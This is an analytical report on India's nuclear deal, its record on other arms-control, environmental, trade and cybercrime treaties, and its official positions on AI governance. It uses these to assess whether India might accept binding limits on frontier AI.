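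Officials in the supplier countries told Hibbs that liability was the biggest obstacle, though they had an interest in blaming an Indian law. Reactors had also become more expensive, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after its AP1000 projects in the United States ran far over budget. India's alternatives to nuclear power, on the other hand, became cheaper. CSIS cites recent Indian auctions in which solar power with storage cost 3.1 to 3.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 6 rupees for nuclear power. Because of these costs, removing the liability law may not revive the American sales, even though the law alone was probably enough to stop them.

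### What the December 2025 act changed

Fifteen years after passing the law, India replaced it with the SHANTI Act, which received presidential assent on 20 December 2025. The act also replaces the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and ends the government's monopoly on generating nuclear power, as Sharma explains in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (2026). Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party, which had fought Singh over the nuclear deal, lost its majority in 2024 and passed the act with coalition partners. Tellis had expected Modi to attempt such a reform only with a decisive majority.

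Under section 16 of India's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (2025), an operator can recover compensation it has paid only if a written contract gives it that right or if an individual meant to cause nuclear damage. The manufacturer of a faulty valve would therefore face no recourse claim unless it had agreed to bear the risk. CSIS says this effectively eliminates supplier liability, which is a little too strong, since an Indian buyer with enough bargaining power could still insist on a recourse clause.

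The act caps the operator's liability for an accident at between 1 billion and 30 billion rupees, or roughly $12 million to $360 million, depending on the size of the plant. The central government covers liability above the operator's share, but the act limits the total for each accident to 300 million Special Drawing Rights, an IMF accounting unit, unless the government raises that limit. This is around $400 million, and a severe accident could cost far more. The government may take additional measures beyond the limit, but victims have no guarantee that it will.

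Private Indian companies can now apply to build and run reactors. A company incorporated abroad would need an Indian subsidiary, a joint venture or special permission. The state keeps sole control of reprocessing and, unless it decides otherwise, of enrichment. The preamble lists the electricity needs of AI and high-performance computing as one reason for the reform, so India's AI plans are now part of its case for importing reactors.

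The act gave American companies an opportunity, but it has not led to any orders. India wants 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, up from about 8 now, and CSIS doubts that nuclear power can compete on cost at that scale. As of late 2026, the six Westinghouse reactors still appear to be a proposal. Holtec, an American company that designs small reactors, received US government permission in March 2025 to share its technology with three Indian companies, which is still far from a sale. In September 2026 Rosatom offered India more large reactors as well as small ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia’s Rosatom offers advanced reactors to support India’s 100 GW nuclear goal* (2026).

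### What the United States went on withholding

Tellis blamed Washington too. Eighteen years after Bush and Singh announced the deal, American officials still routinely refused export licences for goods with only a remote connection to India's nuclear weapons or missiles. The controls covered advanced computing, X-ray equipment, parts for commercial space launches and some unusual materials. Tellis argued that the NPT did not require controls this broad, and that they left many Indian strategists bitter about American promises.

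Tellis was arguing for arming India against China, and he gives no count of refusals, so his article does not show how common they were. But the US Commerce Department kept major Indian nuclear research centres on its list of restricted buyers until January 2025, when it removed three Indian organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. Congress could approve the nuclear agreement in one vote, but officials working under older rules still made thousands of licensing decisions.

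### Three export-control groups and a closed door

India also wanted to help write the rules. Governments coordinate export controls mainly through the NSG and three other groups. India joined one of these, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in June 2016 (Hibbs, 2016). By early 2018 it had also joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. None of the three requires members to comply with the NPT.

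India applied to join the NSG in May 2016 with American support, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. The members met in Seoul that June and agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). All 48 members belong to the treaty, but NPT membership is formally just one factor they consider in admitting a state, and the group included France in 1975, when it was outside the treaty.

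China says it objects to deciding on India alone. It wants NSG members to agree on principles for admitting any state outside the NPT before they discuss particular applicants, according to Dawn's *China against India-specific NSG waiver*. In 2019 Lu Kang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, denied that anyone was blocking India and said the group would not discuss any applicant outside the NPT until it had a plan acceptable to all members (Scroll.in, 2019).

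In practice this works as a veto. The NSG adopts its guidelines by consensus, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), and it has handled membership the same way. China can therefore hold up the principles and, with them, every decision on India. China also encouraged Pakistan to apply alongside India, according to participants whom Hibbs interviewed, so the equal treatment it calls for would also help its ally.

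Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman who now leads the IAEA, worked with American officials to draft criteria that would let India join the NSG and could apply to later candidates, including Pakistan. One government objected to the procedure, and others suspected that the criteria favoured India. Objective criteria might not have settled much anyway, since members would still have had to agree that a candidate met them. South Asian Voices gives the example of Kazakhstan, which claimed to satisfy every written criterion of the Australia Group and still had difficulty joining.

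By 2024, Hibbs found that a significant number of Nuclear Suppliers Group members did not favour admitting India, including some whose governments publicly supported it. Some accounts from 2016 had said that China alone blocked India. One official complained that India had been "difficult" in the three other export control groups it had already joined, but could not give details because of confidentiality rules. India would therefore need China to change its mind, but that might not be enough for admission.

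In a reversal of the arguments over the NPT, India now wants the NSG to judge it on its own record, while Pakistan and China want the same criteria for all countries outside the treaty.

India has lost little trade by being outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Hibbs thinks membership would hardly change its access to fuel or reactors, and the consensus rule that keeps India out also protects its 2008 waiver. But as a non-member, India has less influence over the group's rules. In 2011 the members agreed that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must belong to the NPT. India had no vote on that decision, which closed off a trade that the waiver had left open in principle.

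India is still seeking membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In June 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership in a joint statement, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. A month earlier, Tropepi reviewed the group's work since 2022 in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) and mentioned no decision on any applicant.

### The cost to the non-proliferation regime

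Opponents of the deal feared that it would wreck the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. India had stayed outside the NPT, built a bomb and then gained access to nuclear trade that other countries had earned by agreeing not to build one. They warned that Pakistan would ask for the same deal.

Pakistan did ask for similar treatment, and its NSG application is the clearest case of the critics being right. It has not received a waiver like India's. China has kept selling it reactors, arguing that agreements older than the restrictions cover the sales. Those sales began before 2008, so India's exception did not cause them, though it may have made it awkward for other NSG members to complain.

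The wider treaty has not collapsed either. Tellis concluded in 2023 that the regime had survived, although he had a stake in that answer. The treaty is under strain. Its May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to India's World's *Memo from New York* (2026). But the 2015 conference broke down over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 one over Russia's war in Ukraine, rather than India's exception. It is harder to measure whether the exception made other governments more cynical about the treaty.

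The deal also brought the additional inspections its supporters had promised. India finished placing the 14 reactors under safeguards in 2014, as planned. The benefit was modest, because safeguards on a power reactor are most useful in a country that has no bomb, where they can reveal an attempt to build one.

Outside estimates put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025. Imported uranium may have contributed indirectly to this growth. But Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without a waiver, so India's rivalries with Pakistan and China could explain India's growth without the deal. India has also kept the moratorium on nuclear tests that it adopted before the deal.

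The deal seems to have done less harm than its critics feared, partly because the Nuclear Suppliers Group has not given any other country the same terms. If it had given them to Pakistan, for example, the critics' case would look much stronger. The deal also seems to have done less for non-proliferation than its supporters claimed.

### Which promises survived

India did best where one decision could settle the matter. NSG members adopted the waiver and Congress approved the bilateral agreement, and both have lasted 18 years without a new vote. Promises that depended on later decisions did worse. U.S. presidents backed India's NSG bid but could not get China to agree, and for years they did little about the licensing rules. Two years after India promised to buy American reactors, its own Parliament passed a law that obstructed the purchases.

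Uranium is an exception to this pattern. Each purchase needed another government's consent and a willing company, and India still got its fuel because the sellers wanted the business and had little to fear from it. The three export-control groups are another, because they also admit members by consensus but China belongs to none of them. Needing consent later was a problem mainly when someone who could refuse had a reason to. India therefore has grounds to insist on getting the most important benefits before it takes on obligations, and to put little value on a promise of future membership in any body where China has a veto.

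## Treaties India refused, joined and renegotiated

The nuclear deal applied only to India, but an AI agreement would probably apply to every state that joins, as most treaties do. India's decisions on other treaties of that kind are therefore a useful check on the nuclear case. India refused some of them, joined others at once, and waited to join a few until the terms improved.

### The test-ban treaty and the clause that named India

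India supported a ban on nuclear testing long before it refused to join one. Jawaharlal Nehru, its first prime minister, called for a halt to tests in 1954, and in 1993 India and the United States co-sponsored the UN resolution in favor of a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva to which India belongs, worked on the text from 1994 to 1996. Unlike the NPT, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty applies the same rule to every party, forbidding all of them to carry out any nuclear explosion.

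India objected that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would affect states differently even though the same rule applied to all of them. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states had already carried out about 2,000 tests, and India had carried out one. The five could also keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. India asked for a ban on those methods and a deadline for nuclear disarmament, but got neither. On 20 June 1996 Arundhati Ghose, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, announced that India would not sign. She also cited national security, saying India would not accept limits on its capability while its neighbours continued their weapons programmes and the nuclear powers refused to give up their arsenals.

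Negotiators then included India in the entry-into-force clause anyway. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect only after 44 listed states have ratified it. These were the states that took part in the conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China had pressed for a formula that would include India, Pakistan and Israel. If the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could meet to consider ways to speed up ratification. India saw this as a threat to pressure it after it had already refused, and argued that the clause violated its right to withhold consent.

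This objection is legally weak. Listing a state does not bind it, and the clause gave India a veto over the whole treaty. India's political case was better, because the clause would make it answerable for the failure of a treaty it had never accepted. India blocked consensus in Geneva that August. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it. The treaty is still not in force.

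India would probably have refused the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty even without Article XIV, which made India's ratification a condition of entry into force. India had prepared a nuclear test in late 1995, before the clause existed, and it tested in May 1998. That September, with the clause unchanged, Prime Minister Vajpayee told the General Assembly that India was ready to conclude talks so that the treaty's entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, India faced much less pressure to sign. Even if Article XIV was not decisive, an AI treaty that made India a required ratifier without asking it first would give Indian opponents a grievance.

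### Inspectors in the chemical plants

The same Indian government ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1996, a week before the General Assembly voted on the test ban. India had signed the convention on 14 January 1993, the day after it opened for signature. The convention bans chemical weapons for every party and has no class of states that may keep them. Countries with stockpiles had to declare them and destroy them under inspection within ten years of the convention's entry into force in April 1997. The same deadline applied to the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles.

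In June 1997, India declared a stockpile of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it had renounced such weapons in a 1992 joint statement with Pakistan. The stockpile came to about 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent. India finished destroying it in March 2009, within an extended deadline. It was the third country to finish, after Albania and South Korea, while the United States took until 2023.

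Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go further than anything India accepted in the nuclear deal, where it chose which facilities to list. Inspectors regularly visit civilian chemical plants. Any party can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The inspected country has no right to refuse, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government had used this power in the convention's first quarter-century, so India's willingness to open a military site on demand is untested. The United States weakened the principle of equality in 1998 with a law that lets its president refuse an inspection on security grounds.

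India also got influence over how the convention works. Asia has nine of the council's seats, and four of them normally go to the Asian members with the most significant chemical industries, so India has regularly held a seat. Staying out would have cost India's exporters sales, because parties may not trade some of the listed chemicals with countries outside the convention.

Indian diplomats have often praised the Chemical Weapons Convention as a disarmament treaty that does not discriminate between countries. India's decision to join is the best evidence that they mean what they say about equality, and that India does not object to foreign inspectors as such. But mustard agent was of little military use to a country that could build nuclear weapons, so India gave up much less than it would have under the nuclear test ban.

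### A fund first, then a later timetable

India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol for almost five years. The protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries had released most of these chemicals. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person, as India did, already had ten extra years to comply. But the protocol did not guarantee them a definite sum to help them switch to substitutes, and India and China would not join without one.

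In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund of $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Industrial countries pay into the fund, which covers the agreed extra cost of replacing a banned chemical, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on its executive committee. If they have to vote, a decision needs two-thirds overall and a majority in each group, so neither group can outvote the other. India joined the protocol and its London amendment on 19 June 1992.

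The amended protocol links a country's duties to the help it receives much more firmly than India's nuclear safeguards agreement does. Article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the promised money and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate can notify the secretariat. The parties must then decide what to do at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime. The safeguards agreement sets out no such procedure for India's "corrective measures".

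The protocol also bars its members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out more expensive. This ban and the fund, which made joining cheaper, were both in place before India joined, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. India largely stopped making CFCs in August 2008, well ahead of its 2010 deadline, though industrial countries had stopped in 1996.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment but are powerful greenhouse gases. India had opposed dealing with HFCs under the protocol for years, but in 2015 it made its own proposal, with a long delay for developing countries. The final text has three main timetables.

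| Countries | Years that set the baseline | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrial countries | 2011–2013 | 10 per cent cut in 2019 | 85 per cent cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80 per cent cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85 per cent cut by 2047 |

The later baseline may benefit India as much as the later freeze. Under the amendment, each developing country's limit depends partly on its average HFC use in the baseline years. If use grows by 10 per cent a year, moving those years back by four raises that average by about 46 per cent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). India therefore gets a higher limit as well as more time to reach it. The drawback is that a country has a reason to let its use grow until the baseline years end.

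India ratified the amendment on 27 September 2021. Later deadlines were a smaller concession from the other parties than a permanent exemption would have been, because India ends up with almost the same percentage cut as the industrial countries. They were also less likely to cause resentment, since nine other states got the same dates. But when countries had different deadlines for ending CFC production in the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs from countries where production was still legal into countries that had banned them. Companies could likewise move large training runs to a country with a later deadline for a compute cap.

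### Patents in exchange for trade

India accepted the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property because refusing would have meant giving up much more. India's 1970 patent law allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. Indian companies could therefore legally copy a foreign drug if they found another way to make it, and they built a large industry by doing so. For much of the 1980s, India opposed including patent standards in world trade talks.

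The talks ended in 1994 with a single package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). A government could not join the WTO without accepting TRIPS. India would have lost guaranteed access to other members' markets if it had stayed out. Membership also gave India a ten-year phase-out of the quotas that rich countries had placed on textiles and clothing, two of its main exports. The United States had also put direct pressure on India by withdrawing duty-free treatment from Indian pharmaceuticals in 1992 over the patent dispute.

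TRIPS gave industrial countries one year to comply and developing countries five. Developing countries that had to introduce product patents in a new field, as India did for medicines, had ten years, until 1 January 2005. But from the first day, India had to accept applications for medicine patents and keep them on file, and in some cases it had to give the applicants exclusive marketing rights before 2005. Parliament failed to pass the necessary law. The United States brought a case at the WTO in 1996 and won it on appeal in December 1997, and India changed its law in 1999.

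India continued to influence how TRIPS was applied after accepting it. In 2001, it joined other developing countries in winning a WTO declaration that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. India's 2005 patent law bars patents on new forms of known medicines unless they work better, and in 2013 the Supreme Court relied on this rule to reject Novartis's patent application for a form of the cancer drug Glivec.

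TRIPS is the clearest case of India accepting a rule it had openly opposed. India probably accepted it mainly for access to trade, a benefit unrelated to patents. This suggests India might accept an AI limit it disliked if the limit were part of a package too valuable to reject, but few organisations can offer a package as large as the WTO's.

### Cybercrime and the complaint about drafting

India has not joined the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and help each other obtain electronic evidence. The Council's members drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and other countries can join only by invitation. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, India considered the treaty discriminatory because India had not helped draft it. India also objected to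 Article 32(b), which lets investigators obtain data stored in another member country without asking its government, if someone with legal authority over the data agrees.

The Ministry of External Affairs explained its reasons in written replies to Parliament's Committee on External Affairs around 2020. It supported the convention's aims but considered it a regional initiative, had reservations about some provisions, and wanted a treaty negotiated under the UN. It said it might reconsider the convention after India had settled its data-protection bill. The committee was not fully satisfied and urged the government to use India's strength in information technology to get into regional agreements as well. MP-IDSA (2019), an Indian defence think tank, was closer to the ministry's view and thought training programmes were not enough of an incentive to join a convention with a "two-tier system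 of membership".

A new UN treaty on cybercrime tested how much the complaint about drafting mattered. Russia proposed the negotiations, and in December 2019 India voted for the resolution that launched them. India took an active part in the talks. According to *The UN Cybercrime Convention* (Sharma, 2025), it proposed a crime of cyber terrorism, criminal penalties for companies that carelessly fail to protect sensitive personal data, and a round-the-clock network to take down phishing links. India also wanted "data-oriented jurisdiction", under which a state could claim authority over its citizens' data even when a company stores it abroad. It had already resisted outside rules on data in 2019, when it declined to join the G20's Osaka declaration on data flows.

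Negotiators did not accept India's proposals for control over its citizens' data, according to The Mainstream's *Global cybercrime treaty exposes cracks in digital governance* (2026). Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* reports that India, like Russia, China and Iran, also failed to get a longer list of offences, including some forms of speech. But India did make some gains. The convention has a round-the-clock contact network, although it is for investigations, and lets a state claim jurisdiction over crimes against its nationals and refuse requests for legal assistance on grounds of sovereignty, security or public order.

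The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. By the United Nations' count, 71 states and the European Union signed at the two-day ceremony. India did not, although it had taken part in the drafting.

The Indian government never published a full explanation. Just Security attributes the absence of India and several other countries to internal reasons, such as unfinished reviews and national security. Mondaq, a legal news service, suggested that the convention conflicts with India's data-protection standards and with the 2017 Supreme Court judgment that made privacy a fundamental right. The timing partly supports this, because India issued the rules under its new data-protection law only in November 2025. That month, the Supreme Court also asked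 the government to state its position on the convention.

Rao (2026), in *BRICS 2026 Supported The UN Cybercrime Treaty, Why Didn't India Sign It?*, mentions another possible obstacle. The convention's rules on sharing evidence of "serious crimes" apply to offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and several Indian computer offences have shorter maximums. This was probably not decisive, since the convention also covers the computer crimes it lists, whatever the sentence.

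India hosted the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies on 12 and 13 September 2026, and the leaders' declaration encouraged states to sign and ratify the UN cybercrime convention. Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026) pointed out that India itself had not signed, despite having spent five years negotiating the text. Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar signed it in New York on 25 September. In a post on X quoted in Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026), he gave one reason, that the convention "strengthens international cooperation for a safer digital future."

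The text was the same in September 2026 as in October 2025, so better terms cannot explain the change. A finished internal review could explain it, and so could the growing disadvantage of staying out. Indians lost 228 billion rupees (about $2.7 billion) to cyber fraud in 2024, three times as much as the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026). Many of the scams that target Indians come from compounds in Southeast Asia, and seven countries in that region had signed in Hanoi. India could still ask for evidence through bilateral treaties and Interpol, but Indian police have long complained that bilateral requests do not get them the data they need.

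India may also have wanted a say in how the convention develops. States have yet to settle the procedural rules for the conference that will oversee it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that talks in January 2026 failed over the role of non-governmental groups. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which could reopen the list of offences. No Indian official has publicly given this as the reason, but it would fit what India asked for in the original talks.

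India has signed the convention without reservations but has not ratified it, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database record, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. A state that signs must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies and the treaty enters into force. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and had three in early December 2026, from 96 signatories, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*.

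India can take years to ratify a treaty it has signed. The government told the Committee on External Affairs in 2021 that India's practice is to ratify only after it has changed its laws to match. It signed the UN convention against corruption in 2005 and ratified it in 2011. It signed the convention against torture in 1997 and has never ratified it. India did not follow this practice with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified four years before Parliament passed the law to carry it out. An Indian signature on an AI treaty would therefore be weak evidence that India would soon be bound by it.

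### Which features recur

The table compares these eight decisions, including the nuclear deal. The entries for what India stood to lose by staying out are judgements about its position at the time of each decision.

| Agreement and India's decision | Equal obligations | Part in drafting | Money or access | Later timetable | Inspection | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty: refused, 1996 | Same ban for all, after very different numbers of tests | Yes | Almost none | No | Yes | Low |
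| Budapest Convention: not joined | Same duties, but entry by invitation | No | Evidence and training | No | No | Low at first, then rising |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: ratified, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Trade in chemicals | No | Yes, very intrusive | Moderate |
| Montreal Protocol: joined, 1992 | Lighter for developing countries | Mainly in the 1990 changes | A fund and technology | Yes | No, countries report their own data | Moderate |
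| Kigali Amendment: ratified, 2021 | Lighter for developing countries | Yes | The same fund | Yes, later than China's | No, countries report their own data | Moderate, with trade bans from 2033 |
| TRIPS: accepted, 1994 | Same rules in the end | Yes | Access to markets | Yes, up to ten years | No, but binding dispute panels | Very high |
| UN cybercrime convention: signed in 2026, not ratified | Yes | Yes | Evidence and training | No | No | Moderate and rising |
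| Civil nuclear deal: accepted, 2008 | No, India has its own terms | Yes | Fuel and technology | Reactors listed in stages | Yes, at listed plants | High |

Every agreement India accepted gave it something useful and put it at a disadvantage if it stayed out. The test-ban treaty, which India refused, did neither. The Budapest Convention fits this pattern less well, because India stayed out even though the convention offered much the same help with evidence as the UN convention that India later signed. India may have treated the two differently because it helped to draft the UN text, or simply because cyber fraud had become a bigger problem.

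Indian governments seem to care about equality, as their enthusiasm for the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests, but they have not treated it as a condition for signing treaties. India rejected a test ban that was the same for everyone, and accepted nuclear terms worse than those of the five recognised powers. It was also happy with unequal rules on ozone that favoured it.

A role in drafting a treaty seems nearly necessary for India to accept it, but doesn't guarantee acceptance. India helped negotiate the test ban and sat on the committee that negotiated the NPT, and it refused both. Later deadlines helped with ozone and patents, where India wanted time for its industries to adjust, but a delay would have helped it little in the chemical weapons talks. India has accepted some treaties with inspections and refused others, so inspection alone probably doesn't decide whether it accepts.

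The same cases have another possible explanation. India may accept most agreements that benefit it but refuse any limit on a weapon it thinks it needs, whatever it is offered in return. Of the eight cases, only the test ban would have closed off a military capability India still wanted, and India kept its weapons programme out of the nuclear deal. If this explanation is right and the Indian government came to see frontier models mainly as a source of military power, offers of money and a later timetable might not be enough to get it to accept binding limits.

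Eight cases cannot settle this. Even if each of the six features were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them, so many different rules would fit the table perfectly. The cases also aren't independent, because Kigali amends the Montreal Protocol and India's experience with Budapest affected what it wanted from the UN. Finally, anyone who knows that India refused a treaty will be tempted to score the consequences of staying out as minor.

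Cases outside the table give mixed results. India has refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which has equal duties but would take away a weapon India says it needs on its borders. Its refusal fits either explanation. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement, fits neither very well. India helped negotiate it for seven years and would have gained access to markets and been allowed to cut tariffs on Chinese goods more slowly. It withdrew in November 2019, largely because it feared cheap imports would hurt its farmers and manufacturers.

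## What Indian officials have said about global AI rules

India's withdrawal from the Asian trade agreement shows that taking part in talks is poor evidence that it will accept the result. The same caution applies to its official statements on AI. Signing a declaration has almost no downside for a government. Voting with a handful of other countries against 164, or staying out of an organisation that many of India's partners have joined, does some diplomatic harm and is therefore better evidence of what the government wants.

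### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, India joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the declaration of the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, and promised to work with them on evaluating the risks of AI, according to Organiser's *India, 27 other nations and EU sign first international declaration* (2023). The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, India joined a ministerial statement in which governments agreed to help identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. This is probably the closest India has come to endorsing the idea behind a limit. But the ministers did not agree on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and neither the declaration nor the statement is binding.

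India had more control over the agenda when it hosted the summit. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi covers seven themes, only one of which is the trustworthiness of AI systems. The others are skills, access, energy efficiency, science, economic growth and "democratizing AI resources", which means making computing power and models affordable for more countries. On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in under a thousand words and does not use the words "risk" or "frontier".

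The declaration was vague partly because so many countries had to agree to it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration, in Paris, and in New Delhi it said that it "rejects global governance of AI", according to Civil Society, an Indian magazine. India could not have kept American support for a text with binding commitments, so the voluntary language is weak evidence of what India would accept. The declaration's themes are better evidence, because India chose them as host.

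Some Indian officials take frontier risks seriously. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 name loss of control as a risk. One summit session examined how developing countries could act together on AI safety and standards. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), the government's account of the session, warned that frontier capabilities were advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern them. The declaration did not include these concerns.

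Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power in his summit speech. He argued that both can destroy or do good, and that AI will lead to destruction if it becomes "directionless", according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Supporters of limits could welcome the comparison, since governments do not rely on voluntary pledges to control nuclear material. In India, though, it also recalls the three decades when other countries withheld nuclear technology. Modi did not propose a treaty, inspections or a cap. He told the audience that what AI could do for people now mattered more than what it might do in the future. The comparison shows that he thinks AI is dangerous enough to need direction, but it does not show who he thinks should provide it.

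### Four demands and what each would mean for a limit

Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister of state for external affairs, gave the fullest recent statement of India's position on 7 July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports four demands that Indian officials make often:

- Governments should discuss AI governance at the United Nations.
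- Developing countries must first close their "glaring capacity gaps" if they are to take a meaningful part.
- Humans must keep oversight of AI systems.
- Governance should not stifle innovation.

Human oversight would be the easiest condition for a treaty to satisfy, since almost any limit on frontier models would serve it. A UN setting is also possible, although India has not consistently insisted on one. The day after the New Delhi summit's main session, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative outside the UN on AI and chip supply chains. In November 2026 it also joined the San Francisco Declaration on AI infrastructure, supply chains and technology security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). India seems to want the UN to handle rules that everyone must follow, but not arrangements that secure its own supplies.

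The demand about capacity gaps resembles India's position before it joined the Montreal Protocol, when it wanted a fund set up before it took on obligations. Negotiators could quantify the demand in computing power or training places. But it could also continue indefinitely, because Singh did not define when a gap would count as closed, and frontier AI keeps advancing.

A limit could stifle Indian innovation, depending on where negotiators set it. A high compute cap would not restrain Indian developers today, because none of them trains models near the frontier, but it could stop them from ever reaching it. India objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

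India had made the point about access more bluntly a year earlier, when Sibi George, a senior foreign ministry official, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted". George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, also warned against stigmatising technologies. His objection applies more to export controls than to a cap on training. If a treaty limited everyone's training but let every country use the models below the cap, India could argue that nobody had restricted its access, unless members enforced the treaty by denying chips to outsiders.

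India does not apply even this demand uniformly. In November 2024 it abstained on a Chinese-sponsored resolution about international cooperation on the peaceful uses of technology. The Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures* (2024) affirms that such cooperation matters for developing countries. India may have abstained because it belonged by then to three of the export-control groups that the resolution implicitly criticises.

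The BRICS group has adopted language close to India's. In their 2025 statement on AI, BRICS leaders said that global governance must respect sovereignty, meet the needs of the Global South and operate "under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". A strict reading would leave little room for an international board that licenses training runs, but a treaty that each state enforces at home could still comply.

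India chaired BRICS in 2026. The group's foreign ministers stressed wider access to AI resources when they met in New Delhi in May, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that the leaders recognised at the September summit that AI offers "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development. Every member, including China and Russia, has to agree to these texts, so they record shared positions rather than India's own view. They are also not binding, and India had not yet signed the cybercrime convention that the September declaration endorsed.

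### How India votes on military AI

The General Assembly adopted its main resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, so India's recorded votes on AI concern military uses. The Assembly's First Committee debates these each autumn before the full Assembly votes. The resolutions are not binding, but a government has to take a side in public, and its diplomats often explain why. The table shows India's votes in the committee and the final results in the Assembly. The 2025 results come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

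| Resolution | India's vote | Assembly result (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Against | 152–4–11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Abstained | 166–3–15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | For | 164–6–7 |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | For, but abstained on two paragraphs | 167–5–5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | Abstained | 118–9–44 |

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding each time. In 2023, India was one of five countries to vote against the UN First Committee's first resolution on these weapons, while 164 voted in favour, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2025, India voted for a resolution on the same subject.

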